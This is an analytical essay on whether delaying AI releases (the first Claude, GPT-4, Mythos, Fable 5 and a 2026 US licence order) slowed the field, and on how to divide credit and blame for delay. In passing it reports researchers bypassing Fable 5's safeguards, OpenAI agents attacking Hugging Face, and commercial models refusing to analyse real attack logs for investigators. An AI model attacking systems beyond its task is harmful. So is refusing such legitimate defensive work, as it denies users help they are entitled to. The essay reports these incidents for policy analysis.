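In March 2023 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it had not wanted to speed up the field, and was releasing Claude in March because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was probably the first public equivalent, although nobody outside Anthropic could compare it with the spring 2022 version of Claude. If ChatGPT was the first equivalent, Anthropic's decision delayed public access to such a model by six to nine months at most.

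Of these cases, this one is the most likely to have delayed the frontier. ChatGPT's success set off a rush among technology companies, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks later. If releasing Claude in 2022 would have set off the same rush, Anthropic postponed it by withholding the model. If the rush made progress 20% faster and started seven months later than it otherwise would have, the formula for an unused model gives a delay of roughly five weeks. But a chatbot from a little-known company might not have caused such a rush, in which case Anthropic hardly delayed the frontier.

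OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it under that name on 14 March 2023, but a version was already running Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to its first users on 7 February. No rival released a comparable model in that time. Perhaps the first was Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out a year after the Bing chatbot. But OpenAI spent part of the time on work that any commercial model needs, such as training it to follow instructions, so caution caused less than the full five or six months of delay.

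OpenAI considered how launching GPT-4 would affect its rivals. In the model's system card, a document about its risks, OpenAI gave the danger of a race as one reason for spending months on safety work before the launch. It had also asked forecasters how the launch would affect the pace of AI. They predicted that the launch would speed up AI less if OpenAI waited another six months or publicized it less. OpenAI still launched in March. It had already been using GPT-4 internally for programming and other work, so the delay before launch probably did little to slow its own research.

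### Mythos

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by late February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company still needed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic therefore limited access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These groups were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

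On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with strong safeguards. Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he said the delay let many companies act before facing AI with strong hacking abilities. 新智元 adds that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

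The delay was shorter than four months for finding vulnerabilities, the ability that worried Anthropic most. On 30 April Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available and that Britain's AI Security Institute had found it comparable to Mythos at this task. That was about nine weeks after Anthropic's staff got Mythos and 23 days after the announcement. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) adds that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when its user gave it more help, so the delay may have been even shorter for skilled users.

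Anthropic had expected something like this and wrote in April that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. Training a model takes far longer than 23 days, so OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to the announcement, and the two companies seem to have reached similar abilities independently. The British institute AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models went well beyond that trend.

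Attackers whom OpenAI's safeguards stopped had to wait longer. An open-weight model would let them avoid a provider's safeguards, but in July the best one was still well behind the leading American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Epoch AI puts the lag of open models in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which suggests that one would have matched Mythos Preview in about October or November. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos in April with weak safeguards, withholding it delayed these attackers by roughly half a year.

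There is little sign that withholding Mythos slowed the development of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic itself used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, and it had a newer model ready by June.

Anthropic's latest restriction is too recent to measure. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The public is delayed only once Anthropic would otherwise have released another model. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out 84 days apart, so a halt of a few weeks may delay nothing. If the halt lasts longer, rivals will probably release a comparable model within a few months, since the leading American companies are rarely further apart than that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release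 of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees out of the teams that build its models. Those transfers may delay the frontier more than the release halt.

### The licence requirement of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued a licence order that led the company to switch off its most advanced models for everyone. The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that only trusted partners could use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

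The requirement lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

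Customers were already using the models and would have kept using them, so we know when they would have had access without the interruption. Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days. Some American organisations that run critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days, and foreign partners waited longer. People who needed only some of the models' abilities lost less, because they could switch to a rival such as GPT-5.5.

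The order did not delay the ability that had prompted it. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older public models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Because a public equivalent existed before the order, the limit gives a delay of zero.

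One of the order's legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But Constantin reports that Anthropic had already turned away Chinese-controlled companies. Chinese services would have needed stolen accounts or intermediaries to use the models, so the order mostly cut off people it wasn't aimed at.

The restriction may have slowed Anthropic's own research slightly, because foreign employees lost access too. If the new model made research 8% faster, those employees would lose about one day of progress over two weeks without it, and the company as a whole would lose less.

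The lasting effects could be larger. To get the requirement lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer launched its new models to a small group of partners first. If such reviews become routine, they could delay every major American release by weeks.

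Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the authority to issue the order, since the department had long held that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

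### Who waits longest

Withholding a model can delay the people a developer wants to help more than the people it wants to stop. In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a withheld model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often can't.

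Adversaries and defenders each get an adequate substitute at a random time. A group's chance of getting one in the next week doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. If a group obtains substitutes at a rate of λ a year, its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. At these rates, adversaries get a substitute first about 58% of the time.

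To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each spends with access, giving later years less weight according to a discount rate ρ:

discounted access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

At an illustrative discount rate of 0.10, immediate release would give adversaries and defenders 10 years of discounted access each. Withholding reduces this to 9.05 years for adversaries and 8.75 for defenders, a net advantage to adversaries of about 0.30 years, or three and a half months. At the paper's own discount rate of 0.35, the advantage is 0.18 years. Whatever the discount rate, withholding gives adversaries an advantage if and only if they obtain substitutes faster than defenders do.

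Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey chose the baseline only as an illustration. One incident suggests that defenders can have trouble even with models they are allowed to use. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and evidently waited much less than 1.43 years for this substitute.

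The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but a rival's public release can supply both on the same day, as GPT-5.5 largely did. Withholding therefore makes little difference to who gets access first when rivals are close behind. If a rival releases an equivalent after three months on average, in addition to the baseline routes, both rates rise by 4 per year. At a discount rate of 0.10, the adversaries' advantage then falls from 0.30 years to about 0.01, or four days.

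### Why the advantage does not settle whether to release

Commey warns that even if withholding a model favors adversaries, that alone does not justify releasing it. Withholding still delays adversaries, by about a year on average in the baseline, and it stops casual attackers, who have little chance of finding a substitute. In the baseline, immediate release would give access to the 50% of defenders and 39% of sophisticated adversaries who would otherwise still lack it after one year, along with nearly all casual attackers. A developer also can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

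Commey compares four policies by their total benefits and harms. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders exclusive access for 1.72 years and then publish the model's weights with safeguards. Publishing them with safeguards immediately is almost as good, and keeping the model under permanent control is clearly worse. But when Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent control was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one, so the ranking depends heavily on unknown numbers.

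A head start like the one Anthropic gave its partners helps only if they can protect their systems in time. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, and their exclusive access lasts τ years, the chance that a typical one finishes before adversaries find a substitute and before exclusive access ends is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which means protection takes about five months on average to put in place. The 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 give a 33% chance of success. The chance falls to 14% if the window ends after 23 days, when Willison noted that GPT-5.5 was comparable, and rises to 70% if it lasts a full year.

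Anthropic's partners may have been much faster than this. Some had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and by then software maintainers had fixed the three flaws that Anthropic described in detail. But a flaw remains dangerous on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

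## Should slowing AI earn credit on the same terms as speeding it up earns blame?

Critics of Anthropic blame it for speeding up AI by trying to lead the field. Its defenders point to the models it has held back and the training run it postponed. On the *symmetry view*, if bringing a capability forward by a month is bad, then delaying it by a month is equally good, and anyone who accepts a way of estimating the speed-up must accept it for the delay.

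### Value, causal share and praise

Delaying AI is exactly as good as speeding it up is bad only when we compare the same two dates. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if a capability arrives in January, 9% if it arrives in February and 8.2% if it arrives in March, because safety researchers use the extra time and solve the easiest problems first. Moving the arrival from February to January adds 1 percentage point of risk, and moving it from January to February removes the same amount. But if the capability was due in February, delaying it by a month removes only 0.8 points, less than speeding it up by a month would add. The difference is small for short shifts but can be large for long ones.

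The effect of slowing AI should be measured by the same method as the effect of speeding it up. Suppose a company's nearest rival is one week behind and would carry on regardless. The company's work then brings each capability to the world a week sooner, and stopping would delay the next one by a week. If a defender says the company does little harm because a rival would soon have done the same, they must accept that a pause by the company would do little good. A critic who blames the company for a year of acceleration has to explain why stopping wouldn't earn it a year of credit.

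People often break this rule when they allow for rivals' reactions. If a new chatbot makes rivals hurry, a critic may count their extra speed as part of the harm. When the company keeps a model secret, the same critic should count both the rivals who hurry less and those who use the time to catch up. Almost any company would look bad if its acceleration were counted before offsets and its delay after them.

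People who agree on the method can still disagree about how valuable a delay was, how much of it someone caused, and how much praise that person or company deserves. An earthquake that closes a chip factory for a month may cause a valuable delay, but nobody praises it. A company that gives up its most promising project out of concern for the public deserves praise, even if a rival finishes the same project a week later and the company has delayed almost nothing.

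The table lists common reasons for treating delay differently from acceleration, and what each would change if it were right.

| Reason | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Delay postpones benefits or helps a more dangerous rival | Value of the delay |
| Preventing is different in kind from causing | Causal share |
| Somebody else would have prevented it anyway | Causal share |
| Holding back from harm is only a duty | Praise |
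| The actor was aiming at something else | Praise |
| The delay cost the actor little | Praise |
| Praise and blame require different degrees of freedom | Praise |

How many months the chip controls delayed AI doesn't depend on why officials imposed them. People sometimes dismiss the controls as a way of slowing AI because the officials only wanted an advantage over China. That motive may be a reason to withhold praise from the officials.

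### Whether a delay is good at all

Someone who thinks faster AI is good can accept the symmetry and reverse both judgements, thanking the companies that hurry and blaming the governments that obstruct them. Most people see gains and losses on each side:

value of a delay = harm avoided by being better prepared − benefits postponed − harm from whoever gains ground

Suppose AI at a certain level would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine. Postponing it by a month would then lead to about 83,000 deaths that it could have prevented. If the extra month also reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives on average, about as many as the delay loses. If it reduces the chance by one in 1,000, the gain is almost a hundred times the loss. Nobody knows either number, but a delay can save more lives than it loses even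 if it makes a catastrophe only slightly less likely.

Delaying AI makes it safer only if somebody uses the time to improve safety. Anthropic postponed pretraining to make time for safety work, but chip controls include no plan for using the time that way. A Chinese laboratory with fewer chips also has fewer for safety tests, and the developers who get the chips instead may use them to go faster. A month of delay from chip controls therefore probably improves safety less than a month in which a leading laboratory pauses to do safety work, unless governments or researchers elsewhere make use of the time. Withholding a model to give defenders a head start helps only if they fix their software in time.

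The value of a month also depends on when it comes. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable between the automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that surpasses top experts. In the overhang example, an early pause shortened that period from six months to four, so such a pause may do harm if those months matter most.

By the same reasoning, some accelerations do good. If a company brought the automation of research forward by three months and the later milestone by only one, the period between them would grow from six months to eight. A developer can use this argument to defend building advanced models early. Critics who reject it can't consistently use the same reasoning against early pauses.

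The credit for a delay also depends on who was delayed. Export controls probably slowed Chinese developers, but they may have sped up others, who got the chips that China couldn't buy. That may have made things worse for someone who worries about superintelligence arriving too soon anywhere, while someone who mainly fears that China will get there first would welcome both effects. But a critic who blames Anthropic for bringing the frontier forward can't credit the controls with every month that Chinese developers lost, because the blame and the credit have to be about the same date.

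A company that holds back a model can still release it next month, but it can't take back weights once it has published them. This makes waiting more attractive to a developer that isn't sure what to do. Credit for delay and blame for acceleration can still follow the same terms, because waiting preserves the chance to decide later and a hasty release destroys it.

### Causing and preventing

Many philosophers explain causation by asking what would have happened otherwise. In the standard examples that Collins, Hall and Paul describe in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. This resembles the *but-for test*, the rule that someone caused an outcome if it would not have happened without their act. Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise works the same way for delay as for acceleration.

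Everyday language is less even-handed about hastening and delaying. If lightning burns down a forest in May, we say that it caused the fire, even if another storm would have burned the forest in June. But suppose heavy rain in April keeps the forest too wet to burn in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no June fire, yet hardly anyone would say that the rain caused the June fire. Similarly, people readily say that a company brought about a chatbot that a rival would have built a few months later, but nobody says that chip controls brought about a Chinese model that came out four months late.

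The April rain example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it unacceptable to call the rain a cause. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, is less sure, because the rain is part of the reason the forest was still standing in June, and the standing forest helped make the fire possible. Hall concludes that we use the word "cause" for two relations. One is *dependence*, where the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. The other is *production*, where the earlier event helps bring about the later one through a continuous chain of events. The June fire depends on the rain, but only the lightning produces it.

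People who claim credit for export controls are claiming that the world, or China, went without a model for some months. That absence depends on the controls as directly as a model's early arrival depends on the laboratory that trained it. The two cases do differ, because the laboratory produces a new capability, while a government that withholds chips produces none and the late arrival only depends on its decision. But this doesn't undermine the claim for credit, since nobody making it claims to have produced the late model.

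The difference between production and dependence also doesn't match the difference between speeding up and slowing down. When Washington agreed to license H200 sales, it built no Chinese models, but it lifted a restriction that had hindered building them. Philosophers call this *double prevention*, which means preventing something that would have prevented an outcome. In an example of Hall's, a fighter escort shoots down an interceptor that would have stopped a bomber, and the bomber hits its target. The bombing depends on the escort, but the escort doesn't produce it. If people deserved blame only for what they produce, we would have to excuse the escort's pilot and any official who speeds up AI by loosening a chip control.

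Most people hesitate to call double preventers causes. Henne and O'Neill (2022), in *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals*, describe a case in which Mike accidentally knocks a bottle, and Jack is about to catch it when Peter accidentally bumps into him. The bottle falls and spills. Philosophers and other people alike tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter didn't. But if Peter had held Jack back on purpose, it would be hard to excuse him on the ground that he never touched the bottle.

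Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that double prevention, which is stopping something that would have prevented an outcome, causes the outcome only if the preventer was already at work. On this account, a chipmaker that persuades a government to lift an export control helps to cause the faster progress that follows, but a chipmaker that persuades the government not to impose the control does not. Even if Skow is right about causation, it is hard to see why one chipmaker should deserve more blame than the other when both had the same aim and the same laboratories get the same chips on the same day.

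Backups cause more trouble for people who claim credit. John Collins has written about *pre-empted prevention*, in which one thing prevents a harm that another was ready to prevent. Suppose a fielder catches a ball that is flying towards a window. If a brick wall stood between the fielder and the window, the catch seems to have saved nothing. If the backup was instead a second fielder, who might have dropped the ball, people are more willing to say that the first fielder saved the window.

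Beijing's restrictions on the H200 were a backup of this kind for any stricter American limit. If there was a 70% chance that Beijing would have turned the chips away, and free sales would have brought Chinese models forward by four months, an American ban would have caused 1.2 months of delay on average. Accelerators have to meet the same standard. A company that excuses itself by saying that rivals would have built the same model needs to show that they were almost as certain to do so as a wall is to stop a ball. (When both backups would have worked, the but-for test credits neither, and dividing the credit takes another rule.)

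Pauses and withheld releases are mostly omissions, so whether a company deserves credit for them may depend on whether omissions can be causes. Carolina Sartorio describes a common view, which she disputes, that we are responsible for an outcome only if our actions or omissions caused it, because what they cause seems to be our only connection with the outside world. If this view were right and omissions could not be causes, a company would deserve no credit for withholding a model. The companies that ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause would also deserve no blame, because failing to pause was an omission too.

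Some philosophers treat responsibility for actions and omissions differently. Cyr's *Moral responsibility for actions and omissions* examines the thesis that people are responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it, but can be responsible for doing something even if they could not have avoided it. The thesis has some merit, since a developer without enough servers to offer a model to the public can't take credit for holding it back. Clarke's *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (2011) argues that any full account of responsibility must settle whether responsibility for actions and for omissions equally requires the ability to do otherwise.

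Cyr objects that an omission is sometimes the same thing as an action, and that the thesis then leads to a contradiction. Anthropic's waiting period may be an example. We can say that the company imposes a wait, which sounds like an action, or that it doesn't use its new model for 14 days, which sounds like an omission. The choice of words shouldn't decide how much credit the company gets.

### Duty, motive and cost

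Philosophers have paid far more attention to blame than to praise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* warns against assuming that the two mirror each other. One reason they might not is that people have a duty not to harm others, and a driver doesn't earn praise for stopping at a red light. Similarly, if training or releasing a model would endanger the public, a company that holds back has only done its duty.

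But if holding back is a duty, companies that carry on deserve more blame. Suppose we first score a pause as a generous act, at +10, and carrying on at 0. If we then decide that pausing is a duty, the scores become 0 and −10. The company that pauses loses its praise but still scores 10 points more than the company that doesn't. The duty to refrain from harm also covers only harm that the actor would have done itself. Officials who restrict Nvidia's sales are stopping other people's conduct, so this duty doesn't explain why they should get no praise.

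People do give some praise for doing a duty. Anderson et al. (2024), in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, asked 150 Americans to name one action that was a duty and one that went beyond duty. Participants then rated how much praise someone would deserve for each on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 3.84 for doing the duty and 5.53 for going beyond it. They assigned more blame for failing to do the duty (4.81) than for failing to go beyond it (3.26).

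The same research suggests that praise may make a good action seem optional. When asked directly, people in Anderson et al.'s research expected someone praised for an action to repeat it. But in later experiments, participants who learned that a good action had been praised inferred that it was less common and less expected of people, and thought others would be less likely to do it. If this carries over to companies, congratulating Anthropic on its 14-day wait could encourage it to wait again but lead its rivals to think waiting is optional.

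Motive is a better reason for withholding praise. The officials behind the chip controls wanted an American lead, not slower AI everywhere. If the controls delayed the frontier, they did so by accident, and the officials deserve little praise for it. But if the delay to China was good, the officials can be praised for that, because slowing Chinese AI was one of their stated aims.

Companies' motives are harder to judge because caution can also be good for business. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed a security problem, which gave the company a reason to stop regardless of its views on the pace of AI. Amodei says Anthropic's responsible practices also help it recruit. A company with mixed motives can still deserve some praise, but its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do if caution became unprofitable.

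Developers can deserve blame for speeding up AI as a side effect, even if officials deserve no praise for slowing it as a side effect by the same amount. Developers usually want revenue or scientific success, and don't aim to make their rivals hurry. But if they foresee serious harm and go ahead anyway, they show too little concern for the people at risk. Officials whose plans happen to slow AI show no special concern for the people this helps.

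Judging both sides by the same standard doesn't always favour those who slow AI. Officials who foresee that a control will postpone useful medicine, and don't care, are open to the same criticism as a careless developer. And a developer that could not have foreseen that its product would start a race deserves less blame than one that asked forecasters about the danger and launched anyway.

People also give more praise for a good deed when the person doing it sacrifices more. The restriction on the H20 cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but the company had no choice, so it earns no praise for the resulting delay. The officials who made the rule chose to act, but other people bore most of the cost. Anthropic chose to postpone its own training run and will bear the cost.

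A company also deserves more blame for rushing if it could have waited without losing much than if waiting would have bankrupted it. A larger loss from waiting therefore increases the praise for waiting and reduces the blame for not waiting, as we would expect if praise and blame followed the same rule. We can't infer much about the effect on AI from the size of the loss, since Anthropic's pretraining delay may hurt the company a lot while barely slowing AI.

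### Freedom to do otherwise

Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argues that praise and blame require different kinds of freedom. People who do the right thing for the right reasons are responsible for it even if they could not have done otherwise, but people who do the wrong thing are responsible only if they could have. Dana Nelkin holds a similar view. According to a review of her book, *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin* (2014), people are responsible for an action if they were able to recognise good reasons and act on them. They need the ability to do otherwise only when the action wasn't good or wasn't done for good reasons.

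On Wolf's view, Anthropic's leaders would deserve praise for holding back the first Claude in 2022 even if they were so worried about a race that they could not have brought themselves to release it. But a company would deserve no blame for releasing a model if competition left it truly unable to hold the model back. So if Wolf is right, it is easier to earn credit for slowing AI than blame for speeding it up. People who refuse to praise a pause usually assume the opposite.

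Some philosophers reject this difference and hold that praise, like blame, requires the ability to have acted otherwise. This disagreement may matter little in practice. Anthropic held back its first Claude for most of a year, and OpenAI spent months preparing GPT-4 before launching it, so companies can evidently wait even under competitive pressure. Governments had choices too, since the United States imposed, lifted and rewrote its chip rules within a few years.

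Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that even if praise and blame require the same control, we need stronger reasons for believing that someone had it before we treat them as blameworthy, because blame can do them serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* likewise observes that misplaced blame feels deeply unfair, partly because being blamed is unpleasant and damaging in a way that being praised isn't.

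We can extend this idea from control to causation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one company sped up AI by a month and a 60% chance that another slowed it by a month. That may be enough to thank the second company but not to punish the first. Both estimates use the same method, as the symmetry view requires, but the standard of proof is different. The standards shouldn't differ too much, though, because undeserved praise can also do harm. A government that overestimates what a voluntary pause achieved may decide that it doesn't need a law.

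### How people actually judge

Experiments show that most people blame others for bad side effects far more readily than they praise them for good ones. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. In one version he learns that it will also harm the environment, and in the other that it will help. In both, he says he doesn't care about the environment at all, and the programme has the expected effect.

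Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When his order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, compared with 30% who said he had intentionally moved them out of it when the order did that. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

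Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which tested psychological findings in many samples and settings, repeated the experiment. The page *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* in FORRT's replication database lists the effect in that study as 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. It also lists a second successful replication from 2018.

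The best evidence about a whole population comes from Germany, where Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people for *Quantifying the Knobe effect*. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5% judged it intentional, while only 7.5% of those who read about the benefit judged it intentional. On a scale from 1 to 6, blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44. The difference in judged intention was about 11 percentage points larger among managers than among other people, and about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration background.

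Judgements about intention account for only part of the difference between blame and praise. Among Germans who thought the chairman had acted intentionally, blame was still 1.4 points higher than praise, about half the overall gap of 2.7 points. The gap was about the same among those who thought he had not acted intentionally.

*Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, an Iranian study by Rasouli Manesh, failed to find the effect. Rasouli Manesh gave each of 416 university students one of 16 stories, half about harms and half about benefits, with 26 students per story. The small groups probably don't explain the result, since 26 people on each side would normally be enough to show a difference as large as Knobe's. The effect may depend on the story or the culture, which is a reason for caution in applying it to AI companies.

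In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003) asked 189 Yale students about people who did good or bad things, either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. The students blamed people less for bad acts done on impulse, but praised impulsive good acts about as much as deliberate ones. In one story from a later experiment, Jack gives his only jacket to a homeless man, either deliberately or out of uncontrollable sympathy. In another, he smashes a car window, either calmly or in uncontrollable anger.

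This seems to be because we assume people are glad of their good impulses and regret their bad ones. In a second experiment, with 47 students, Pizarro and colleagues added that the person would rather not have had the good impulse, and praise fell. In a third, with 37 students, they asked how much each person wanted to have the impulse. After they controlled for the answers, the difference between praise and blame was no longer statistically significant. The pattern appeared in all three experiments, but every participant was a student at Yale.

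If people judge companies in the same way, a developer that pauses in a panic after an accident could get as much praise as one that planned its pause, as long as it seems glad to have stopped. A developer that rushes out a model while scrambling to keep up with competitors could be partly excused. That would partly offset the harsher treatment of harmful side effects, so we can't predict from these experiments alone how the public would compare a particular pause with a particular release.

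Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, found that people make finer distinctions when they blame than when they praise, and found weaker evidence that blame is also more extreme than praise. Anderson (2020) proposes that blame is mainly for punishing people and showing one's own moral character, while praise is mainly for building relationships with those who would make good partners.

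These findings describe how people judge but don't show that they judge correctly. Harsh blame might deter reckless companies even if it exaggerates the harm they did, but its deterrent value wouldn't change how many months they took off the timeline. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about whether people who call the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional are mistaken. If these people are mistaken, their judgements are a bias that a fair assessment should correct. If they are responding to the chairman's lack of concern, the case for the asymmetry depends on the argument about indifference, which would be just as strong if only a minority agreed with it.

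The experiments also can't show whether slowing AI is a harm or a benefit. Someone who fears a catastrophe will probably see faster AI as a harm, and will say that a company that ignored the danger caused that harm intentionally. A patient waiting for a cure may judge the delay from chip controls the same way. Both would blame more readily than they would praise, but for opposite decisions.

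## Dividing credit among several parties, and setting it against acceleration

A capability reaches the world when the first developer delivers it. If developer i can deliver on day d_i, then:

arrival = min(d_1, d_2, ..., d_n)

One developer can bring forward the date an AI capability first arrives by getting ahead of the rest, but delaying that date requires every developer that could deliver sooner to hold back. If each of five leading labs independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Bans on chipmaking tools have the same weakness, since China can buy from any country that still sells an adequate machine.

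Companies can speed up AI development without an agreement, but Amodei wrote in his September essay that limits on its pace need the whole industry, and that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He proposed outside evaluators as a step Anthropic could take alone.

### Two labs wait, or two labs hurry

Suppose labs A and B could each release a capability today, and lab C could release it in 90 days. A and B both wait 60 days, so the capability arrives 60 days late. If only one had waited, the other would have released it today, with no delay.

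Without A's wait, the capability would have arrived today, so the but-for test credits A with all 60 days. It credits B with 60 days for the same reason. The credits add up to 120 days, twice the actual delay.

Now suppose A and B both plan to release in 60 days, but both hurry and release today. If A had kept to its plan, B would still have released today, and vice versa. Under the but-for test, then, neither is responsible for any of the acceleration, even though the capability came 60 days early.

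The *Shapley value* avoids this imbalance by treating the labs as if they decided one at a time and averaging the days each adds over every possible order. When both labs wait, the first to decide adds no delay and the second adds 60 days. Each lab is first in half the orders, so each gets 30 days of credit. When both hurry, the first to decide adds 60 days of acceleration and the second adds none, so each gets 30 days of blame.

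The two results always match if we compare the same two plans. A lab adds as much to the delay in one order as it adds to the acceleration in the reverse order, so the averages are equal.

The essay *Shapley values* (2019) recommends this method over the but-for test and lists the method's main properties. The shares add up to the total, equal parties get equal shares, and a party that never makes a difference gets nothing. Lab C couldn't have released any sooner, so it gets no credit for the 60 days. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame. It shows that this is the only rule that divides all the blame, ignores the parties' names, and gives a party more blame when it contributes more to the blame of every group.

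The but-for test and the Shapley value disagree less when one lab has a lead. Suppose A could release today and B in 30 days, and both hold back until day 60. A could have delayed the capability by 30 days on its own, while B alone could not have delayed it at all. The Shapley value credits A with 45 days and B with 15. The but-for test credits them with 60 and 30, for a total of one and a half times the actual delay, compared with twice the delay if both could release today.

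The 90 days before C can release may also depend on A and B, because leaders who slow down can slow their followers too, as the AI Futures Project argues about China. If each day that A and B wait delays C by half a day, A and B can hold the capability back for up to 180 days instead of 90.

The but-for test can also give too little credit for a delay. American and Chinese limits on the H200 might each have been enough to keep the chips out of China. If so, and if keeping them out caused a four-month delay, the but-for test gives neither government any credit, while the Shapley value gives each two months. An acceleration can need two parties, such as a government that licenses a chip sale and another that permits the import. The but-for test then assigns each of them the full blame. The direction of the error depends on whether every party was needed or any one was enough. Delaying a capability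 at the frontier usually requires every leading lab to wait, so the test tends to give labs that wait too much credit.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question of the but-for test with a matter of degree:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the party in question. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote could change the result, so N is 5 and each has a responsibility of 1/6.

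When A and B both wait, each has a responsibility of 1, like a majority voter in the 6–5 election. When both hurry, A's choice would matter only if B had kept to its plan, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. This measure gives the same result as the but-for test for the delay and the Shapley value for the acceleration, so it is also more generous to the labs than a symmetric measure would be.

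The answer can also depend on small differences in timing. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. In their more detailed model, Suzy caused the bottle to break and Billy did not. If company A releases its AI model an hour before company B, B could escape blame in the same way, which seems a poor rule when both were racing.

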